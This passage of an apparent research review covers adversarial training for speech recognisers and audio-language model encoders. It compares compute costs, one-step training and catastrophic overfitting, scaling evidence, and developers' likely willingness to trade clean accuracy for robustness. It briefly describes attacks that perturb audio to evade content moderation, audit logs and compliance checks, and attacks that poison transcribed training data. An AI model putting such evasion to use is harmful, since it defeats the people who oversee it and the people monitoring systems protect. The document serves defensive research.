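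The same correction makes the prediction for TransferBreaker worse. With the fixed overhead included, TransferBreaker is predicted to take 9.7 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but it took 12.4 times as long. The close match with the uncorrected prediction of 12.3 may therefore be a coincidence. Nafez and colleagues don't break down the time, so the cause of the extra hour per epoch is unclear. Alternating between two large models on a GPU with little free memory could be part of the cause.

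When batches are small, the measured factor of seven is a better guide for planning than the counted factor of 8.7. With large batches, fixed work is a smaller share of the total, so the ratio should move towards 8.7.

### An illustration for pretraining

Whisper's original training set contained 680,000 hours of audio, about 22,700 times as much as the Polish set. Multiplying the Whisper-medium times by that factor gives the GPU-hours for one epoch:

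- Ordinary training would take about 9,500 GPU-hours.
- Standard adversarial training would take about 66,000.
- TransferBreaker would take about 118,000.

On 64 such cards with no loss of efficiency, one epoch would take about six days with ordinary training and 43 days with standard adversarial training.

These hours are not a forecast for a real cluster. Data-centre GPUs are faster than an RTX 4090 and have more memory, so they can process larger batches, but they lose time exchanging gradients with each other. Padding alone could make the figures several times too high. Whisper pads every input to 30 seconds, and the Polish recordings are single sentences. If they average five seconds, the encoder processes six hours of input for each hour of speech, whereas long pretraining recordings would fill the 30 seconds.

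The ratio between ordinary and adversarial training time is more reliable than the hours themselves, because most of these differences affect both kinds of training. But the ratio holds only if adversarial training needs no more epochs, and Joshi and colleagues had trouble getting a recogniser to converge when they trained it adversarially from scratch.

A developer can avoid most of this compute by hardening an existing pretrained encoder. At the measured rates, one epoch of standard adversarial fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of speech would take about 97 GPU-hours, compared with 14 for ordinary fine-tuning.

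### One-step training

Replacing ten PGD steps with one FGSM step cuts the number of passes from 26 to 8. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that a single step can work on images if the search starts from a random perturbation instead of zero. The table below gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results. The second-to-last column shows accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. All six networks used the same techniques to speed up training.

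| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| The same, step 1.25 times the budget | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| The same, step twice the budget | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training, eight replays | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45% accuracy under attack in six minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD recipe on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a better learning-rate schedule, half-precision arithmetic and a different network, which together cut PGD training itself to 17.5 minutes. Switching to one attack step made training another 2.8 times faster. Nafez and colleagues already used mixed precision and trained for only four epochs, so a speech developer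 should expect a speedup closer to 2.8 times.

The two networks with 0% accuracy under attack suffered what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack without becoming robust. Suppose its loss is 0.2 on a clean recording, rises to 3 when the perturbation reaches half the budget, and falls back to 0.2 at the full budget. An FGSM step goes straight to the full budget, where the loss is 0.2, so training doesn't correct the weakness at half the budget. PGD takes smaller steps and reaches the peak. A random start helps because the network then also trains on perturbations of intermediate size.

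The collapse can be sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained an image network with FGSM, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Clean accuracy, measured every 100 batches, rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, and the directions of the one-step and multi-step attacks went from similar to unrelated. When Pan moved the weights gradually from a robust average to the collapsed state, robustness fell by 69% to 77% but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so training exerts almost no pressure to undo the collapse.

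A developer who watches only clean WER and the training loss could mistake this for success, because clean errors drop. Even a multi-step test can mislead if it is weak. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack broke the network. A proper check can be quick. On CIFAR-10, a ten-step attack on 1,000 validation images adds about 9% to the passes in an epoch of one-step training.

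Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights, which drifts much more slowly than the weights themselves, and resets the weights to that average when validation robustness drops. This prevented collapse in every run, with about half the compute of multi-step training on CIFAR-100. Resetting the weights doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the average drifts too, so Pan had to add penalties that keep the outputs for clean and perturbed images close together.

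*SORA* (2026) reviews other remedies, including larger random starts and step sizes that adapt during training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast methods on equal terms. The best multi-step version on CIFAR-10 took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. LIET, a one-step method, took 2,605 seconds and reached 50.0%, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 80.7% compared with 82.4%. Some other methods were unreliable. ELLE averaged 32.5% across three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed.

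One-step training may be least suitable for large perturbation budgets. *Make Some Noise* (2022) found that ten-step PGD was more robust than one-step methods by a margin that grew with the budget, and that even two-step PGD could collapse. The 22 dB training perturbations for speech are louder than the test perturbations, so they may well be large enough to cause these problems, though image and audio budgets aren't directly comparable.

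The few speech results are discouraging. Jati and colleagues' FGSM-trained speaker network failed against PGD, but it also failed against FGSM, which a network that has collapsed in the usual way resists well. Joshi and colleagues found that FGSM-trained networks did better than PGD-trained ones under FGSM and worse under iterative attacks, but the undefended network did better than both under FGSM. For transcription, *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* used one-step examples, which took about 8 units of compute by the pass count, but tested no attack that could have revealed a collapse.

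Training with more than ten attack steps may bring little extra robustness. In tests by Jati and colleagues, accuracy at the usual perturbation budget was 48% under a ten-step attack and 43% under a 100-step attack, so the ten-step attack did most of the damage that the longer one could. They didn't have enough compute to train with more than ten steps, even though their network had only 219,000 weights.

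### "Free" adversarial training

A weight update already computes almost everything needed for a PGD step. Shafahi and colleagues get the gradients for the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass, then update both together. To give the perturbation several steps, they train on the same batch *m* times in a row. They divide the number of epochs by *m*, so the total number of updates stays the same as in ordinary training.

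"Adversarial Training for Free!" reports training a CIFAR-10 network in 785 minutes by replaying each minibatch eight times. The network was 86.0% accurate on clean images and 46.2% accurate under a 100-step PGD attack. Training with seven-step PGD took 5,418 minutes and gave 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.3% under the same attack. Increasing the replays from two to ten reduced clean accuracy from 91.5% to 83.9%.

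This saving requires an ordinary training schedule with many epochs. Shafahi and colleagues could divide their number of epochs by eight, but Nafez and colleagues fine-tune for only four. With eight replays, matching the compute of ordinary fine-tuning would leave time for half an epoch, so the model would train on only half of the 30 hours of audio. Keeping all four epochs would take eight times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as ten-step PGD. Similarly, once Wong and colleagues had shortened the training schedules for images, free training and seven-step PGD both took about 17.4 minutes to reach 45% accuracy under attack.

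Recycling gradients can also make training unstable. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports this for image networks and suggests that batch normalisation is the cause. Batch normalisation mixes statistics from different images, and the network may exploit those shared statistics when the same batch is used for both the attack and training. Whisper's Transformer layers normalise each feature vector separately, so this particular problem shouldn't arise there.

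*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes another way to save computation, called YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"). YOPO runs the full network to find the gradient at the output of the first layer, then reuses that gradient for several updates of the perturbation, which need only the first layer. In a matched comparison on images, Shafahi and colleagues found that free training and YOPO gave almost the same accuracy under attack, 48.03% and 47.98%. YOPO doesn't depend on replaying batches, so it may suit short fine-tuning runs better than free training, but its accuracy on speech is unknown.

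### Perturbations computed in advance

A developer who computes perturbations on a frozen public model can store and reuse them. Nafez and colleagues' search on that model starts from zero, so it should find the same perturbation for a recording in every epoch, provided the developer doesn't alter the recordings between epochs. Over four epochs, ordinary training takes 12 units of compute per recording. Robust training needs 104 units if the developer repeats the search every epoch, which is 8.7 times as much. Storing the perturbations would reduce this to 44 units, 20 for a single search and 24 for the weight updates, or 3.7 times as much as ordinary training.

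The perturbed copies take up as much space as the original audio, about 3.5 GB for 30 hours at 16 bits per sample. If another team had already published them, robust training would need only twice the compute of ordinary training. Like ROSETok's stored recordings, however, the copies protect less well against other attacks.

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes carrying each image's perturbation over from one epoch to the next and improving it, so that each epoch needs fewer new steps. These perturbations still adapt to the changing network, unlike those from a frozen model. But a speech model trained for only four epochs would have few chances to benefit.

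Another option is to perturb only some of the recordings. If a fifth of them get a ten-step perturbation and an extra update, the average compute per recording is 3 + 0.2 × 23 = 7.6 units, or 2.5 times that of ordinary training. Kürzinger and colleagues perturbed a small share of their batches, but with one-step examples, so their results don't show how much protection against PGD would remain.

### Updating part of the encoder

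Freezing some of the encoder's layers saves little time. Each PGD step changes the audio, so it still has to run the whole network forward and backpropagate the gradient to the input. If a developer trains only the upper half of the layers, a weight update takes 2 units of compute instead of 3, because the lower half needs no gradients. This cuts the total for ten-step training by 8%, from 26 units to 24. Freezing does save memory, since the optimiser stores no state for frozen weights. Nafez and colleagues give no timings for partly frozen encoders.

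Leaving out the language model saves far more compute. An encoder the size of Whisper's largest has about 0.6 billion weights and processes 1,500 positions per segment, while a typical audio-language model passes 750 vectors to a language model with seven billion weights. If computation is roughly proportional to weights times positions, the encoder accounts for about 15% of the total. A feature-matching loss uses only the encoder, so each PGD step would take about a seventh as much compute as a step through the complete model.

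## Whether the costs shrink with larger models and more data

Without adversarial training, larger speech models often resist attacks better than smaller ones, but even the largest are easy to fool. The best evidence on whether scale reduces adversarial training's loss of accuracy on clean inputs comes from image models, where the loss shrinks with scale but doesn't disappear. The ratio of adversarial to ordinary training compute hardly depends on model size, though a long training run gives the developer more ways to reduce it.

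### Resistance without robust training

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) compared many ordinarily trained recognisers on noise, accents, sound effects and attacks. It ran a white-box PGD attack on each recording at four levels, from a faint 40 dB to a loud 10 dB, and measured how much word error rate (WER) rose. The table gives the average rise on LibriSpeech. The training hours include audio without transcripts.

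| Model | Weights (millions) | Training audio (hours) | Clean WER | Rise under attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-base | 74 | 680,000 | 5.9% | 96.7 |
| Whisper-small | 244 | 680,000 | 4.3% | 71.1 |
| Whisper-medium | 769 | 680,000 | 3.9% | 51.9 |
| Whisper-large-v2 | 1,550 | 680,000 | 3.9% | 43.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 95 | 960 | 3.7% | 53.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 | 960 | 3.0% | 44.3 |
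| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 317 | 60,000 | 1.8% | 58.0 |
| HuBERT large | 317 | 60,000 | 2.1% | 50.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 964 | 60,000 | 2.1% | 54.4 |
| Canary-1B | 1,000 | 85,000 | 1.7% | 61.7 |
| MMS-1B | 965 | 55,000 | 15.4% | 44.6 |

Larger models do better within the Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 families but worse within HuBERT. Comparisons within a family are the fairest because the models share a design. When Shah and colleagues fitted a line to the results from all their models, those with more weights tended to have a smaller rise in WER, while more training audio made only a minor difference.

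Clean accuracy predicts robustness to attack only weakly. Canary has the lowest clean WER in the table but one of the larger rises in WER under attack, and the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 is both more accurate and easier to attack than the version with 960 hours of audio. This is partly because measuring the rise in WER favours models that already make many errors on clean speech. MMS-1B and Canary have similar total WERs under attack, 60% and 63%, even though the rise is much smaller for MMS-1B.

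A model's design can affect its robustness more than its size does. On recorded talks, the attack raised WER by 18 points for wav2vec 2.0 large and by 64 for Whisper-large-v2, which has five times the weights and 700 times the training audio. Larger models can also be more vulnerable when the attacker uses a single perturbation for every recording. Averaged over the English datasets, that attack raised WER by 2.7 points for Whisper-base, 3.7 for Whisper-medium and 6.2 for Whisper-large-v2.

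An earlier study, *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022), isolated the effect of data better by comparing Whisper-small with a Transformer of 165 million weights trained only on LibriSpeech. The two models had similar WERs on clean speech (2.0% and 2.4%) and under a white-box attack at 40 dB (61.5% and 63.2%). In white noise as loud as the speech, Whisper-small had a WER of 52% and the other model 89%. Whisper's huge training set therefore brought a large gain against random noise but almost none against an optimised perturbation. The comparison slightly favours the smaller dataset, because its recordings match the style of the test recordings.

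Model size helped more than data in the same experiment. WER under the 40 dB attack fell from 96% for Whisper-tiny, which has 39 million weights, to 39% for Whisper-medium and 34% for Whisper-large. The last step, from medium to large, doubled the model's size but lowered WER by only five percentage points. The attack still raised Whisper-large's WER about 21-fold, from 1.6% on clean audio. It was also a weaker attack than the one Nafez and colleagues used, since a 40 dB perturbation has one-twentieth the power of their 27 dB perturbations. These figures are rough because the test used only 75 recordings, but they give no reason to expect that a somewhat larger Whisper would be safe.

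Results from other fields are mixed too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks on image models falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in weights. However, its attacks are random noise, masks and ordinary corruptions, which larger Whisper models also handle better. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested text models with one, three and eight billion weights. Inserting a sentence fooled the larger models more often, but the three-billion-weight model was generally the most robust.

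Adversarial training may make the effect of scale more predictable. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025), which studies text search, found no usable relation between size and adversarial robustness in ordinary models. After adversarial training, both robustness and search quality followed smooth curves as the models and datasets grew. A developer therefore can't judge how a robust speech model would scale by attacking ordinary ones.

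### Clean accuracy lost by four recognisers

The four recognisers that Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned differ in size, so comparing them gives a first indication of whether larger models lose less accuracy. The table shows how many points higher clean WER was after standard adversarial fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic | Average | Relative increase | WER under transferred attack |
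|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 31% | 41% |
| Whisper-medium | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 22% | 48% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11% | 43% |
| MMS-1B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 29% | 38% |

The smallest model loses the most on average, but the largest loses the second most, and of two models of about the same size, one loses nearly twice as much as the other. In Arabic, the largest model loses the most. The order of average losses is the same with TransferBreaker, at 4.1 points for wav2vec 2.0, 2.6 for MMS-1B, 2.2 for Whisper-medium and 1.2 for the turbo model. The order is therefore probably not specific to one training method, although both sets of figures use the same baselines and test recordings.

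These figures don't isolate the effect of model size, because too much else varies. The two Whisper models differ from wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B in input, pretraining and output. Nafez and colleagues also used the same learning rate and number of passes for all four models, which may suit some better than others.

The closest available size comparison is between wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B, which share an input format and a training loss. MMS-1B has three times the weights and loses 1.1 points less on average. It loses less in Polish and Portuguese but more in Arabic, so the average could easily change with another choice of languages. The models also differ in more than size, since MMS-1B covers many more languages and has small added layers for each one.

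The two Whisper models are about the same total size, but the turbo model combines a much smaller decoder with the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, which is about twice the size of Whisper-medium's. Its smaller loss of accuracy could be because a larger encoder has more room to be both accurate and robust, because a small decoder spreads fewer errors, or because OpenAI trained the two models on different amounts of audio. The turbo model kept its accuracy without giving up protection, since its WER under transferred attack is five points lower than Whisper-medium's. But its advantage on clean speech comes only from Polish and Portuguese.

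Nafez and colleagues also ran TransferBreaker with far less data, which bears on the theory that scarce data causes the loss. They fine-tuned Whisper-medium on about 2.5 hours of Finnish and 2.3 hours of Vietnamese, and expanded each set fourfold with ordinary augmentation. Clean WER was 1.8 points higher in Finnish and 1.4 points higher in Vietnamese than after ordinary fine-tuning. When the same model was trained on about 30 hours per language, the increases were 2.4 points in Polish, 2.6 in Portuguese and 1.5 in Arabic.

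Training on a twelfth of the data therefore didn't cause a larger loss of accuracy. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because a model trained on so little speech stays closer to its pretrained state and has less improvement to lose. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered WER by 4.0 points in Finnish and 6.7 in Vietnamese. With TransferBreaker, 45% of that improvement was lost in Finnish and 21% in Vietnamese, compared with 42% in Polish, 27% in Portuguese and 11% in Arabic. The differences between languages are larger than any effect of the amount of data.

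Larger models might also lose less accuracy to a defence that doesn't involve adversarial training. Olivier and Raj added random noise to each recording before Whisper-base transcribed it, which cut WER under the 40 dB attack from 80% to 21% but raised clean WER from 3.4% to 9.6%. Larger Whisper models should lose less clean accuracy because they cope much better with noise. When white noise was as loud as the speech, Whisper-base had a WER of 78% and Whisper-large 33%. However, Olivier and Raj tested the defence only on Whisper-base.

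### What a controlled speech experiment would measure

Researchers have already measured how ordinary recognisers improve with scale. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which *x* is the number of weights, the amount of data or the compute:

$$L(x) = L_{\infty} + \beta\,x^{\alpha}$$

Here *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large *x* gets, and the second term shrinks as *x* grows because α is negative. Fitting this curve separately for ordinary and adversarial training would show whether the drop in clean accuracy disappears with scale. The gap between the curves closes with scale if adversarial training raises only β, but part of it is permanent if adversarial training raises *L*∞.

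Suppose the clean loss is 0.10 + 0.20/√*x* with ordinary training and 0.12 + 0.40/√*x* with robust training, where *x* is model size relative to a small model. The gap between them is 0.22 for the small model, 0.12 at four times its size and 0.04 at a hundred times its size, but it never falls below 0.02. A developer who tested only the two smaller models would see the gap nearly halve and might wrongly expect it to vanish at larger sizes.

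No speech study appears to have fitted such a pair of curves. The Whisper models would suit the experiment because they share the same basic design and range from 39 million to 1.55 billion weights. A team could fine-tune each size with and without adversarial training on the same recordings, then repeat the test with ten times as much speech. The team would also have to report every model's WER under attack, to show whether a larger model kept its clean accuracy only because it gained less robustness.

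### Clean accuracy in large robust image models

Image researchers have trained robust networks at much larger scales. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) varied the size of the network and the number and quality of its training images. It used CIFAR-10 and added up to hundreds of millions of images produced by generative models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained networks with up to a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

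The table compares their results with those of smaller experiments. The ordinary and robust networks in each row don't always have the same design, so the gaps between them are approximate.

| Experiment | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original images (Yang and colleagues) | 93.8% | 83.5% | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 79 million weights, synthetic images | About 100% | 93.1% | About 7 |
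| CIFAR-10, over 300 million weights, synthetic images | About 100% | 93.7% | About 6 |
| ImageNet, best networks cited by Nafez and colleagues | 87.8% | 77.0% | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, up to a billion weights, web images | At least 87.8% | 83.9% | At least 3.9 |

Larger models and more data clearly reduce the loss of clean accuracy on images. The gap on CIFAR-10 falls from about ten points to six or seven, even though the ordinarily trained networks used for comparison have become more accurate. The ImageNet gap of 3.9 points is a minimum, because an ordinary network trained on a billion images would probably be more accurate than the one used for comparison, which reaches 87.8%.

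More data seems to have helped more than larger networks. Wang and colleagues trained their two largest networks on the same images. The larger one was 71.0% accurate under attack, compared with 69.8% for the other, but both were 83.9% accurate on clean images. Similarly, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compared networks of three sizes without web-scale data. Their accuracy on clean images was 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7%, and the paper estimates that adversarial training lowers this accuracy by about ten points for such networks.

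Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate how far scaling could go. They fitted a curve with a term that shrinks as the network grows, a term that shrinks as the dataset grows and a constant that never shrinks:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The loss *L* mixes clean and attacked performance, so the curve doesn't predict the clean loss separately. According to the fit, accuracy under attack can't exceed about 90%, compared with 73.7% for the paper's best network. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs of the time.

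The ceiling exists partly because some attacks change what the image shows. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Average human accuracy across all the attacked images was 90.5%, assuming that people would get the others right. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 invalid because they no longer showed anything clearly or appeared to show something else. Three people from the same team are a small sample, but their score closely matches the ceiling from the fitted curve.

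A speech recogniser would have a similar limit with pairs such as "fin" and "in", which no amount of data can separate if the *f* is faint enough. The loss on clean speech could therefore level off above zero, though probably only slightly, because few consonants are that faint.

### Large robust encoders inside language models

A robust encoder that classifies well can still produce poor input for a language model. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) put the two largest encoders from Wang and colleagues into the vision-language model LLaVA. They trained LLaVA with the new encoders in place, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues swapped a robust encoder into a finished model. The table compares these encoders with the original CLIP encoder and with the feature-matched version from Schlarmann and colleagues. COCO scores measure how well captions match ones that people wrote,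 and TextVQA scores measure how well the model answers questions about writing in the picture.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1 | 0 |
| CLIP, feature-matched | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4 | 9.7 |
| Large robust encoder (ViT-H) | 108.4 | 73.6 | 25.1 | 15.9 |
| Larger robust encoder (ViT-G) | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

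The large encoders are about twice as robust as the feature-matched one on captions, but they lose more on clean pictures. With the larger encoder, the clean score is 13% below the original on captions and 45% below on TextVQA. Malik and colleagues describe the large encoders' clean performance as comparable to that of the best existing robust methods, which fits the caption results better than the TextVQA results. Reading small print depends on fine detail that a general caption can ignore. By analogy, an audio-language model with a robust encoder might still summarise a conversation well but be much less accurate when asked for a surname or a quiet background sound.

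The large encoders' training target may explain some of this loss. They were trained on captions and then on ImageNet's class names, and an encoder can do well on both without preserving the detail needed to read small print. Schlarmann and colleagues found that training on class names reduced LLaVA's performance more than feature matching did. Training on a billion images with an unsuitable target may therefore preserve less of an encoder's ability than a short run with a good one, but nobody appears to have combined feature matching with adversarial training at the larger scale.

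Architecture can also affect how much accuracy adversarial training costs. *RobustART* (2021) trained image networks on equal parts clean and perturbed pictures, with a perturbation budget of only half a step on the 255-step pixel scale. Clean accuracy rose for Transformers and fell for convolutional networks, so comparing a small convolutional network with a large Transformer would confuse the effect of architecture with that of size. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) avoids this problem by comparing sizes within each family. Larger networks were more accurate after adversarial training, but the best of them was still significantly less accurate than the best network trained normally.

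The image results justify some optimism about speech, but the image experiments were much larger. Wang and colleagues trained on perturbed images from the start and used over a billion of them, whereas Nafez and colleagues adapted speech recognisers that were already trained, using about 30 hours of speech per language. Bartoldson and colleagues generated extra training images, and speech developers could similarly generate extra recordings with a text-to-speech system. However, low-quality synthetic images helped less, so synthetic speech that blurs faint consonants might not teach a recogniser to keep them.

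### Whether the compute multiple falls

Model size has almost no direct effect on the factor by which adversarial training multiplies compute, because a larger network slows the search for perturbations and the weight updates in the same proportion. Nafez and colleagues measured a factor of about seven for both wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper-medium, which has more than twice as many weights. Because the factor is similar, adversarial training adds more compute in absolute terms when the model is larger.

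Large training runs make it easier to use fewer attack steps. Wang and colleagues began with a long stage that saved compute by using small images and weak attacks, then ran a short stage with full-size images and stronger attacks. In tests on a smaller network, using one attack step instead of three in the long stage halved that stage's compute. Accuracy under attack stayed at 52.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.0%. Without the short final stage, accuracy under attack was only 39.3%.

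The largest networks appear to have been trained with two attack steps in the long stage and three in the short ones. By the pass count, two steps and a weight update take 7 units of compute, compared with 3 for ordinary training. The long stage processed 5.12 billion images of 84 by 84 pixels, which accounted for about 93% of the image patches in the run. If compute is proportional to patches, the whole run took about 2.4 times as much as ordinary training on the same schedule, far below the multiple for ten steps.

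Shrinking the images saved even more time, but it would speed up ordinary training just as much, so it doesn't lower the multiple. The equivalent for speech may also work badly. A dog is still recognizable in a smaller photograph, but halving a recording's sampling rate from 16,000 to 8,000 hertz removes everything above 4,000 hertz, much as a telephone codec does. Shorter clips would be a safer way to save time, provided the encoder doesn't pad them back to 30 seconds.

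A speech developer could copy the change in attack strength more directly by using one attack step for the first 90% of updates and ten for the last 10%. With a clean copy included in every update, the average would be 9.8 units, or 3.3 times the compute of ordinary training. The main risk is catastrophic overfitting. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, the one-step recipe gave disappointing robustness in the largest network, and adding a second step fixed it. Larger speech encoders might also need more steps than small ones, which would reduce the saving.

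Scaling curves can also help developers avoid wasting compute. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best robustness on CIFAR-10 with 20% less training compute by choosing a better balance between network size and data. They also estimate that a network half the ideal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute. The extra training would be worthwhile for a widely used speech encoder, because a smaller encoder processes every recording faster.

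## Whether developers of open audio-language models would accept the costs

Judging by what they measure and promote, developers would probably refuse a visible loss of clean accuracy in their main release, though some might publish a separate hardened version. The loss would probably be small in everyday use but large compared with the gaps between leading models, and less demanding defences already stop many jailbreaks. Alibaba's Qwen team, which describes its training in the most useful detail, doesn't discuss the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in those descriptions.

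### What developers disclose

Qwen3-Omni is an open model that takes text, images, audio and video. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) reports that the Qwen team replaced Whisper with an encoder trained from scratch. The training data was 80% Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts, 10% speech in other languages and 10% general audio understanding. The team then trained the encoder with the language model frozen, and finally trained all the parts together. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process for the next model.

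| | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | April 2026 |
| Access | Downloadable weights | API |
| Audio used to train the encoder | 20 million hours | 40 million hours |
| Encoder during later training | Trained | Trained |
| Feature vectors per second | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Headline result | Best open model on 32 of 36 audio and audio-visual benchmarks | Best results across 215 audio and audio-visual subtasks and benchmarks |
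| Adversarial training | None disclosed | None disclosed |

The team may have used adversarial training without disclosing it, since companies often leave out parts of their data and safety work. Anyone can check Qwen3-Omni by downloading it and measuring its errors under a standard white-box attack, but API access to Qwen3.5-Omni doesn't allow the same test.

Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral use encoders derived from Whisper, and researchers have measured how easily Whisper fails. Olivier and Raj point out that Whisper's developers relied on a very large dataset and used no data augmentation. Further training inside an audio-language model could have made these encoders more robust, but ordinary fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech barely helped in the one test of this.

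The Qwen team promotes accuracy on ordinary inputs, and its audio results include one safety test. Qwen3-Omni scores 99.3 out of 100 on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. A robust encoder could hardly improve that score, so its benefit wouldn't show in the team's published results.

The team also dropped an earlier training stage that trained the encoder and adapter jointly with a frozen language model, because the encoder might learn to compensate for the language model's limitations and perceive less well. Given that concern, the team would probably reject a robust encoder that made perception measurably worse.

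### Accuracy gaps between leading models

Adversarial training raised word error rate (WER) by 20% to 24% in relative terms in both the English and the multilingual experiments. If Qwen3-Omni's WER rose by the same proportion, the model would lose its lead on three of the four English test sets below. The last column is a projection, and the other figures are the Qwen team's own measurements.

| Test set | Qwen3-Omni | Best model from another developer | Qwen3-Omni's WER raised by 20–24% |
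|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, easier set | 1.22% | 1.39% (GPT-4o-Transcribe) | 1.46–1.51% |
| LibriSpeech, harder set | 2.48% | 2.84% (Seed-ASR) | 2.98–3.08% |
| Fleurs, English | 2.72% | 2.94% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 3.26–3.37% |
| Common Voice, English | 6.05% | 7.79% (Voxtral Small) | 7.26–7.50% |

Few users would notice the projected increase in transcription errors. LibriSpeech's easier test set contains roughly 53,000 words, and the model would get 130 to 155 more of them wrong, or about one extra mistake in every 350 to 400 words. But Qwen3-Omni's lead over GPT-4o-Transcribe on that test set is only about 90 words, so a developer that advertises the best result on the benchmark would lose that claim.

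The projected loss is also about as large as the gain from one Qwen model to the next. On English Common Voice recordings, WER fell from 7.61% for Qwen2.5-Omni to 6.05% for Qwen3-Omni and 4.83% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. A relative increase of 20% to 24% would raise Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's WER to between 5.80% and 5.99%, almost the level of Qwen3-Omni. The reports on those two models came out seven months apart, so a developer could see robustness as setting transcription accuracy back by about half a year.

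A model with a large enough lead could lose some accuracy and stay ahead. The team measured a word error rate of 1.11% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on the easier LibriSpeech set and 3.36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a robust Qwen model would still be far ahead. Averaged over 60 languages in Fleurs, the rates are much closer, at 6.55% for Qwen and 7.32% for Gemini, and a relative increase of more than 12% in Qwen's error rate would reverse the order.

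These projections assume that WER would rise by the same proportion in a much more accurate model, which nobody has tested. If it instead rose by 3.9 percentage points, as in the multilingual experiments, Qwen3-Omni's WER would go from 1.22% to 5.1%, more than three times the projection in the table and worse than any rival's figure.

Adding the points directly isn't justified, because they come from different recordings in other languages, where the ordinary models already made 16 errors per 100 words. Polish isn't among the 19 languages in which Qwen3-Omni accepts speech.

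The relative increase could also be wrong in either direction. Many of the errors that remain at a WER of 1.2% may be rare names or mistakes in the reference transcript, which robust training wouldn't multiply. But a very accurate model may rely on faint cues, and would then lose more accuracy. A developer could settle this for its own model by adversarially training one copy and testing it on the same recordings.

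### Reasons to pay

Public weights let an attacker compute white-box perturbations, and models fine-tuned from those weights inherit the weakness. Other systems already build on the Qwen encoder. According to *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), Qwen's transcription models begin with the same two training stages as Qwen3-Omni. *OmniCodec* (2026), a system that compresses speech, music and other sounds, takes information about meaning from the Qwen3-Omni encoder. Hardening one encoder could therefore benefit many later projects.

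According to Nafez and colleagues, an attacker might make speech unreadable to a machine to avoid content moderation, keyword searches, audit logs or compliance checks. In each case, any wrong transcript helps the attacker, who doesn't need to choose the words. This is the kind of attack that adversarial training has been shown to weaken, so the operator of one of these monitoring systems has a stronger reason to want a robust encoder than the operator of a general assistant.

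Developers also have their own reason to accept the costs, which is to protect their training data. Olivier and Raj warn that an attacker could corrupt text datasets that a recogniser generates from audio. The Qwen team trained the Qwen3.5-Omni encoder on 40 million hours of speech transcribed by Qwen3-ASR. If doctored recordings caused Qwen3-ASR to produce false transcripts, the errors could enter the next encoder's training data.

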